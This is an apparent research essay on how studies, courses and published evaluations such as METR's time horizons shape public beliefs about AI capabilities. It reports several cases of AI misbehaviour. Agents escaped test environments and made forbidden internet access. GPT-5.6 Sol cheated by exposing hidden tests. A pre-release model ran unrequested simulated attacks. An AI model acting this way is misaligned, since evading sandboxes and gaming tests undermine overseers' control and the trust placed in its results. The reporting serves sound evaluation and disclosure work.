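No study has tested whether any of this would convince more people that AI is capable. It should at least make people's beliefs more accurate, and it would be worth doing for safety reasons even if it convinced nobody.

### The objection that this means waiting for harm

Waiting for harm is a poor way to inform people. Incidents come at unpredictable times, and each shows people only one kind of capability. A break-in, for example, is little evidence of whether AI can do legal work or biology. The worst incidents might also come too late to learn from. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

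The objection is a good reason to keep using demonstrations, published tests and courses rather than rely on incidents. But incidents will happen whether or not anyone plans to learn from them, so it is still worth handling them well.

Companies can also disclose problems before they cause harm. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using the improvised message board and that there had been instances of forbidden internet access. If OpenAI had published this in June, the public could have learned before the attack that its agents were getting out of their test environments, though the story would have been smaller and fewer people would have read it.

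## Do facts, forecasts and AI courses change people's minds?

Even a few minutes of reading or hearing about AI can change how dangerous people think it is. The effects on the policies they support are mixed, and few experiments asked what people think AI can do. One experiment asked a related question, whether AI would replace human work. Articles warning of AI's dangers probably didn't make people more likely to think it would, though they did make people more pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

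### Forecasts with a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI if they hear that it will arrive sooner. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs such as software engineer, legal clerk, teacher and nurse. The date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

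Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted much the same policies. Forecasts with nearer dates generally didn't raise concern more than those with distant dates, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The groups that read a forecast also expected automation at most slightly sooner than the control group did, judging by UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

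Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* specifies that the worry was about losing a job within the next decade. This is odd because a forecast for 2060 gives people little reason to fear for their jobs before 2034.

Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable. A believable forecast can change someone's estimate more than a dramatic one. Suppose someone expects transformative AI in 2070 and updates by taking a weighted average of that date and a forecast they have just read. A forecast of 2026 given 5% of the weight would move their estimate about two years earlier, while a forecast of 2060 given 40% would move it four years earlier.

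Credibility might also explain why the theory behind the experiment failed to predict the result. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about distant things, and an abstract threat might be expected to worry them less. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, which describes a test of the theory in several laboratories, lists improbability as a kind of distance, alongside time and space. The 2026 forecast, though near in time, would therefore have been very distant for someone who thought it was absurd.

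This is a guess, because the study did not test whether people believed the forecasts. The 2060 result could also be partly due to chance, because it is one of several results and nobody would have predicted it.

The data are two and a half years old. In March 2024 few people had seen an AI agent do a long piece of work, so a repeat of the experiment might find that people now take near dates more seriously. But people who dismissed the 2026 date have been right so far, because AI has not displaced workers across all those professions, which makes the study a poor example of capability denial. It also points to a risk of publicising early dates. A prediction that something will happen within two years is soon tested, and sceptics will remember if it fails. Forecasters who give a probability and define the event in advance at least make it clear how wrong they were.

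A more personal message may affect policy views more than a date does. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Even then, a change in policy views need not come from a change in beliefs about AI. In Battiston and colleagues' own experiment with political statements, all three statements, including the optimistic and pessimistic ones, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies by similar amounts. Because opposite messages had similar effects, the most likely explanation is that both simply got people thinking about the subject.

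### An evening at Harvard

A public talk lasts longer than a survey message and lets the audience argue back. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares opinions before and after one such event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

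About 180 people came, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The changes were largest among people who had heard little about the subject before.

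| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all. The averages are rough because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. Moving up one range could therefore count as a 20-point increase.

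These people had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Their typical estimate before anyone spoke was about 50%, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who think AI is a glorified autocomplete probably didn't attend, so the event can't show how they would react.

The study also had no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates after any hour spent thinking about extinction, or because they felt they ought to after listening to Soares, although the survey was anonymous. An organiser could easily address part of this problem by randomly choosing half the audience to answer before the talk and half afterwards, so that nobody sees the same questions twice. Soares also co-wrote the evaluation of his own talk, and it would help if someone other than the speaker wrote it.

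Most importantly, the survey asked about extinction, not about what AI can do. A person could raise their estimate of the risk because they now expect more capable systems, think such systems would be harder to control, or trust the companies less. They could also become more afraid of AI in 2035 while remaining just as convinced that today's chatbots are useless.

The change in confidence is a reason for some caution. People's average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had known little. Kestin and Soares treat this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but an hour with either side's best speaker can also make a newcomer too confident. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards the people who knew least gave higher estimates than the experts. If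 the talk had only taught newcomers what the experts already knew, the two groups' estimates would probably have stayed close. However, there were only ten experts, all self-described, and they could easily be wrong.

### Headlines and wording

Headlines can affect what people think AI is capable of, at least when they are about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Apart from a control group, who read no headlines, each participant read five with short introductions, all on one subject: threats to humanity's existence, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ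 between groups.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. As a share of each scale's length, the increases in the third experiment were about 3% on the ten-point scale and 6% on the five-point scale. The headlines probably do have an effect, but it is small and depends on how the question is asked.

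The question also measured belief in AI's capability only loosely. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone might give a higher answer because they think companies are careless. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question could mix capability with likelihood and impact, and added separate questions about those two. Even a perfect version would have measured belief in AI's capability to cause disasters, not its capability to write software or find a tumour on a scan.

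The experiments mainly tested whether talk about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as some critics fear, and found no consistent evidence that it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise language models, accepts this as evidence about individuals but points out that such talk could still draw funders' and regulators' attention away from present harms.

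Another criticism, made by Bender and Inie, is that verbs such as "think" oversell AI. If they are right, people who read the same facts in plainer words should come away with different beliefs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about language models or about the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. Half of these texts used human terms, and the rest avoided them. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

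The wording made little or no difference. The researchers used 13 measures, including whether people thought AI would equal doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, which is close to a belief about capabilities. For 12 of the 13, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions. The exception was the question about teachers, where the overall result was inconclusive and the texts about language models gave weak evidence of an effect. This counts against the idea that a communicator can correct people's beliefs by avoiding a few verbs. Years of such language may still have an effect, because the experiment changed only what people read in one sitting, and they had all already had years of exposure.

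Hou and colleagues gave a further 97 people articles about catastrophic risks, partly to check whether one sitting could change anyone's mind. It did make these readers much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human work hardly changed. On the combined measure of those views about work, the hypothesis of no change predicted the data about seven times better than the hypothesis of a change (a Bayes factor of about 7).

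This result is the best evidence here that a frightening text can change how people perceive AI's risks while leaving their expectations of its abilities roughly the same. It isn't conclusive, because the combined measure mixes beliefs about what AI will manage with preferences about whom people would rather see, and the separate questions about doctors and teachers were inconclusive. The researchers also compared this group only with its own earlier answers.

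Campaigners often test messages for another purpose, to find out what gets people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want public pressure for AI regulation. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages in October 2025, four at a time, and pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message might still change minds, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did. Even the top message might leave people no better informed. A message about a child harmed by a chatbot can get someone to sign a petition whatever they think of AI's capabilities.

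### Facts about work

For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three two-minute videos in November 2025. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another evidence that it may displace workers, and the third, for the control group, listed neutral facts about AI companies.

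The productivity video had no significant effect on average. This is not very surprising, as more than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI and about three-quarters had teams that used it every week. The video did make managers keener to promote AI at work if their teams used it little, if they had less authority over technical decisions or if their executives gave AI less support. As at Harvard, the message had most effect on people who knew less to begin with. Such people can therefore be the most receptive to good evidence about AI, but also to sales pitches for bad products.

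The displacement video had a much larger effect. Managers who saw it became less willing to adopt or promote AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two in three fell below the control group's average instead of one in two. They also planned to employ slightly fewer people. They saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, even though hearing that AI can replace workers might be expected to convince managers that it is good at the work.

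Neither video was tested mainly for its effect on beliefs about what AI can do, so some of the managers may well have come to think AI was more capable while becoming less keen to use it. A public agency that judged its information campaign by whether people adopted AI afterwards would have concluded that the campaign had failed with any such managers.

Facts about jobs can also calm people. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) found that research-based information about the likely effects of automation reduced concern in the United States and Germany, depending on what people had believed about the future. Both studies used facts from real research, and together they suggest that the choice of facts matters a great deal. A communicator who wants people to hold accurate beliefs should present the evidence for and against displacement together, and expect a smaller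 reaction.

In a newer experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos about economics in late June. One video explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make workers more productive, and the control video covers the Coase theorem, which is about bargaining. Half of the participants also answer questions that begin by reminding them of advances in AI, which should show how much of any effect comes from having AI in mind. The registry entry dates from 18 June, before data collection was due to finish, and gives no results. The planned outcomes are beliefs about jobs, incomes and policy, so the experiment will provide little evidence on whether a video can correct someone's view of what AI can do.

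### How people think chatbots work

Many people misunderstand what a chatbot does when it answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. The survey offered respondents four descriptions of what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question.

| What the AI is doing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
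| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

The second answer is right, and random guessing would have picked it 25% of the time. Regular users picked it 27% of the time, no better than others, so using a chatbot evidently doesn't teach people how it works.

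The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is an obvious cause of too much trust. If it did, a confident reply about a court case would mean that the case was on file. But the same belief could also make people underestimate AI, because a system that only retrieves answers can't solve a problem that nobody has solved before or fix a program it has never seen. Someone who believed this would assume that an AI had found a new mathematical proof somewhere rather than worked it out. None of the surveys tests whether the belief makes people trust a chatbot's facts too much and expect too little of its problem-solving. It would be easy to check by asking people how they think a chatbot works and then having them guess its scores on factual questions and on unfamiliar problems.

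Teaching people that a chatbot predicts the next word, rather than looking up answers in a database, may not be enough, because people also use "it only predicts the next word" to dismiss AI. A course that stopped there could lead people who trust chatbots too much to conclude instead that chatbots can't do anything, so the teacher should also show a model solving some hard problems.

Only 51% of people in the same survey knew that an AI hallucinating means it makes things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Yet *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026) found wide awareness of hallucination among 960 American participants, who were given short stories about a fictional chatbot going wrong instead of being asked for a definition. The participants came from an online research panel, so they may be more used to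 technology than most people. But it also seems likely that many people have noticed chatbots inventing things and don't know the word for it, so a teacher can save some time by starting with what students have already noticed.

Participants in that study knew less about failures they couldn't see in a chatbot's output, such as those caused by how developers collect data, so a course would have to explain these from scratch.

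### More knowledge does not guarantee agreement

Even AI professionals disagree about the technology's risks and prospects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students rated their agreement with nine statements. 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. All the respondents had training or experience in machine learning, so a short course in how the technology works is unlikely to end such arguments among the public.

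The least concerned people in the survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with different aims would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Field concludes that communication should begin with these ideas. That might help, but the survey can't show that it would. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on the subject, so they would have been both worried and well read whether or not the reading caused the worry. Participation was also low, at about one in ten of the people Field invited.

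What people learn from a course also depends on its purpose. Li and colleagues cite a common definition of *AI literacy* as a set of skills for evaluating AI critically, working with it, and using it as a tool. Recognising AI's strengths and weaknesses is just one of the 17 skills listed with that definition. Researchers test literacy with knowledge questions, project work or self-ratings. Someone could do well on all of these and still be years out of date about what the best systems can do. A higher literacy score is therefore evidence that a course has corrected people's beliefs about AI capabilities only if the test included questions about them.

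Courses for students, the public or officials could have more effect than a video, because people have weeks to practise and can ask questions. The experiments with short messages can't show how much more, but they suggest that beginners' views will change most and that teachers should check the direction of the change.

### Correcting underestimates without creating overtrust

A course that aims only to impress people is likely to make them overestimate AI instead of underestimating it. Strong examples raise people's estimates of what AI can do on all tasks, including those it does badly. Someone who used to think a chatbot was useless might start pasting its legal citations into a brief without checking them. Researchers call this uncritical acceptance of a machine's output automation bias. Three teaching measures should reduce this danger.

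The first is that AI abilities are uneven. AI systems can solve an advanced mathematics problem and then get a simple fact wrong. Most people expect a system that can do hard things to do easy ones too, because that is how people work. A course should pair each impressive success with a failure of the same system, on the same day if possible, so that people learn to judge AI task by task instead of deciding whether it is "good" overall.

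Error rates should be given as numbers, because "it sometimes makes mistakes" could describe a system that fails once a week or one that fails half the time. If a model gets 95% of citations right, a document with 40 citations will contain two wrong ones on average. If the errors are independent, only about 13% of such documents will have none. A lawyer who does this calculation will see why the model is worth using and why she still has to check every citation.

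Every claim should also carry a date and the name of the system. The claim that AI scores 5% on the hardest FrontierMath problems was accurate in July 2025 and badly wrong by September 2026. If a slide shows the date, participants can at least see that the figure is old. Teachers should retest their examples of AI failures before each course, because showing a failure that the newest model no longer makes will lead people to underestimate it. They should check examples of success just as carefully, because a free chatbot may not be able to do what a laboratory's best model did.

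### A sample exercise

This exercise takes about half an hour and needs a model that the teacher has already tested. The teacher runs each of four tasks 20 times, using different examples, and records every result.

1. The teacher names the model, the date of the test and the tools the model had.
2. Participants estimate how often it succeeded at each task, and say whether they would check its answer before relying on it.
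3. The teacher shows all the results and reads out one success and one failure for each task.
4. Participants work out how far off they were and in which direction.
5. They then estimate how a newer model would do, and the teacher keeps these answers for the next session.

The tasks should include some that people tend to underrate and some that they tend to overrate. In the invented results below, the participant at first thinks of the chatbot as a database, so she trusts it to recall facts but expects little of it when it has to solve problems. The last three columns give her estimates before any teaching, after a course of impressive demonstrations, and after a balanced course.

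| Task, without web search | True success rate | Before | After demonstrations | After a balanced course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short working program | 80% | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| Solve an unfamiliar logic puzzle | 70% | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Name the source of an obscure quotation | 50% | 90% | 95% | 60% |
| Give a small museum's opening hours | 40% | 90% | 95% | 45% |
| Average error, counting direction | | 0 | +32.5 | 0 |
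| Average size of error | | 45 | 32.5 | 7.5 |

Before the course, her overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so a survey that asked her how good AI is in general might find nothing wrong, even though her estimates are off by 45 points on average. The demonstrations make her estimates somewhat more accurate, but she now overestimates the model at every task. An organiser who looked only at the two tasks she used to underrate would think the demonstrations had worked very well. Only the balanced course leaves her with a good idea of when to rely on the model.

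The teacher could also test officials' decisions by giving each of them 20 answers from the model about their own area, half of them wrong, and letting them check as many as they like within a time limit. The teacher would then count how many wrong answers each official accepts and how many right ones they reject. Both counts are needed because an official who has only learned to distrust AI will reject the right answers along with the wrong ones.

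Participants should take the test again some months later, with a newer model and new tasks. This would show whether they are repeating the old success rates from memory or have learned to ask first which model is involved and what anyone has measured. That habit will remain useful as success rates change.

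## What makes a published evaluation convincing to a sceptic?

METR's chart of time horizons may be the best-known test result in AI. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox recommends it to policymakers who have time to follow only one indicator. Each number on the chart depends on choices that never appear in headlines. Most of these choices are reasonable, but a sceptic who first hears of them from a critic will wonder what else the tester left out.

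### From a timed task to a headline

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of these tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The professionals are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" would take a new hire two hours, but someone who knows the code could possibly do it much faster.

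Each AI model then attempts every task about six times, and METR's reviewers look for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

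The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours could come with an 80% horizon of three hours or 71 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was near the lower figure, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

A model can reliably pass some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

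The curve can also produce a shorter horizon from better results. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, as expected, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve and stretching its far end.

### Why METR distrusts its longest estimates

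To find out where a model starts to fail, a tester needs enough tasks that are too hard for it. METR (2026) had 228 tasks in January, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. According to METR's analysis in March, one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four.

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public would have lowered the estimate from 12 hours to about 7. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

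The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore much better evidence against the claim that progress has stopped than for any exact number of hours.

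Even the trend in time horizons needs careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the result that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. He also notes that most of the human times are estimates. His headline leaves out the kind of work and the success rate (normally 50% for METR's main figure). A manager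 who read only the headline might expect the model to reliably complete a week of anyone's work.

METR's staff complain about this too. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people read too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways" (quoted in Thompson).

### One model, several scores

In September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation's test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test.

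The lower score is better for comparing models, because every developer's model is run with the same harness. The higher score is a fair measure of how well a product built on Astra can solve the puzzles. A sceptic can reasonably complain that OpenAI promoted the higher score, but the best score in March was 0.5%, so even the lower one is a large improvement.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by finding ways to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in one case it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

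| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The figure of 11.3 hours could be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

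Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that developers long cited to advertise their models' coding skill. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Even a perfect programmer might therefore have scored only 84% on the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Auditors have also found many faulty problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

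### Tidy tests and ordinary work

The best sceptical argument at the end of 2026 is that tests like these are too tidy. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI. The tasks that AI completed 80% of the time were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment by Naam to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

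Some of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. A company's own engineers know their code and finish sooner than METR's contractors would. Naam cites estimates that this could account for as much as a tenfold difference, which would still leave METR's figures three or four times too long.

OpenAI's data show progress. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring model training but only 25% of jobs writing code to run models. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Naam accepts that AI is improving, but argues that it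 is improving much more slowly on real work than the forecasts imply.

Epoch AI got a similar result on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor called such tests a welcome change and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short. This doesn't show that he changed his mind, but he is one of the best-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI, and he approved of a test that models could do badly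 on.

Many people also want tests of what they use AI for. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* describes an analysis of the 100 most common types of task people gave Anthropic's chatbot. Reviewing someone's work was part of 58.9% of them, but no major benchmark tested it. The study dates from 2025, but a teacher who wants help marking essays still learns little from a competitive programming score.

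### What to publish with a score

These disputes suggest a standard for anyone who wants a sceptic to take a result seriously.

1. An independent tester should run the test, and say who paid for it and who could change the text. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said so at the top and added that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
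2. The tester should fix the method before seeing any results. That includes the harness, the number of attempts and how to score cheating. Otherwise a sceptic can suspect that the tester chose between 11.3 and 270 hours according to which looked better.
3. People should do the same tasks, and the tester should say which human times are measurements and which are guesses.
4. Failures should appear beside successes, by type of task. OpenAI's 79% and 25% are more useful together than their average would be.
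5. The tester should report what the AI's work cost and what a person's would have cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Depending on the model, AI was better value than people up to a budget of somewhere between $0 and $3,300, and beyond that people were.
6. The headline figure needs a range, which should cover other reasonable ways of doing the calculation as well as chance.
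7. One plain sentence should say what the score does not show.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, a summary might read: "On METR's software tests, this model's 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if we count cheating as failure and over 270 hours if we count it as success. We don't trust either number, and neither measures how the model would do in an ordinary office." Such a summary would attract less attention, but a sceptic who checked it would find that the tester had hidden nothing.

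Most people will never read all seven items. They matter because someone the sceptic trusts, such as a journalist or a colleague who writes software, can read them and say whether the result holds up.

### Which publishers to read

No publisher is both fully independent and able to see everything inside an AI company.

| Publisher | Independence | Access | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' system cards | None, since the company reports on itself | Complete | Specialists looking for details and admissions |
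| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that relies on companies' cooperation | Some models before release | Officials and security staff |
| METR | Nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, though they can restrict what it publishes from inside them | Public models and some internal data | Researchers and policy staff |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit that has taken money from OpenAI for test problems | Mostly public models | Journalists and people following trends |
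| Stanford AI Index | University project | Mostly other people's published data | Readers who want a yearly overview |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent scientists with government backing | Published research | Governments |

When a developer releases a model, it describes the model's tests and risks in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, rates the model's abilities in hacking and biology as "High" on the company's own scale. Readers can't easily check such ratings, but a card is often the only source for tests that need access to unreleased versions.

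The UK institute sometimes gets that access too. In September, it reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off carried out an attack nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI on FrontierMath, because OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see a large share of them. In January 2025, Epoch admitted that it should have disclosed this sooner.

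The Stanford AI Index and the International AI Safety Report mostly summarise other people's results. They are good for someone who wants an overview from a source without a product to sell. But according to Fox, METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, so a sceptic who sees the same time horizons in the chart and the report has seen only one piece of evidence.

METR's recent work inside Anthropic shows how far access and independence can conflict. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic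 had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. One of the report's co-authors also received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

To its credit, METR disclosed both facts, but readers still have to take the main conclusion largely on trust, and a sceptic can reasonably decline to. Two weeks later, OpenAI published richer data of its own and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure.

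### Testing a disagreement together

People who disagree could design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

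Neither side moved much towards the other. The worried group ended at about 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. But the disagreement was about risk over a century, and people who disagree about what AI can do this year should find it easier to agree on a test.

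Naam's dispute is a good candidate for testing. Suppose one side thinks the 80% horizon on real work is 16 minutes, and the other accepts the figure of nearly nine hours extrapolated from METR's chart. On METR's curve with β at 0.6, the first side should expect AI to succeed at about 64% of one-hour tasks and the second at about 94%. They could draw 50 such tasks at random from a company's files and have its engineers mark the results without knowing who did the work. The first side would predict 32 passes and the second 47, and a result near either number would be hard for the other side to dismiss.

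Bets also force people to say what would prove them wrong. The journalist Timothy Lee and his friend Ryan Avent bet on the future of self-driving cars in 2010. Lee won in March 2026, and the two discussed the outcome on his podcast. The bet took sixteen years to settle, which is a long time for a policymaker to wait.

Even when a bet has clear rules, people can disagree about who won. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 an AI image generator could correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes. Three months later he announced that he had won, but readers disputed whether the pictures matched the descriptions, and he withdrew the claim. He claimed victory again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), after a newer model drew all five.

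Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed to let a panel of judges settle their bet. Marcus wins unless AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus would win even if AI could do seven of them, which would make it extremely capable, so the number of tasks completed matters as well as who wins.

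### Do published results change beliefs?

None of the studies discussed here showed a published evaluation to randomly chosen members of the public and then measured what they thought AI could do. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines about catastrophe, and Menon and Zhang used forecasts about jobs. The publication standard above should help people judge results more accurately, but it may not persuade more sceptics than a press release would.

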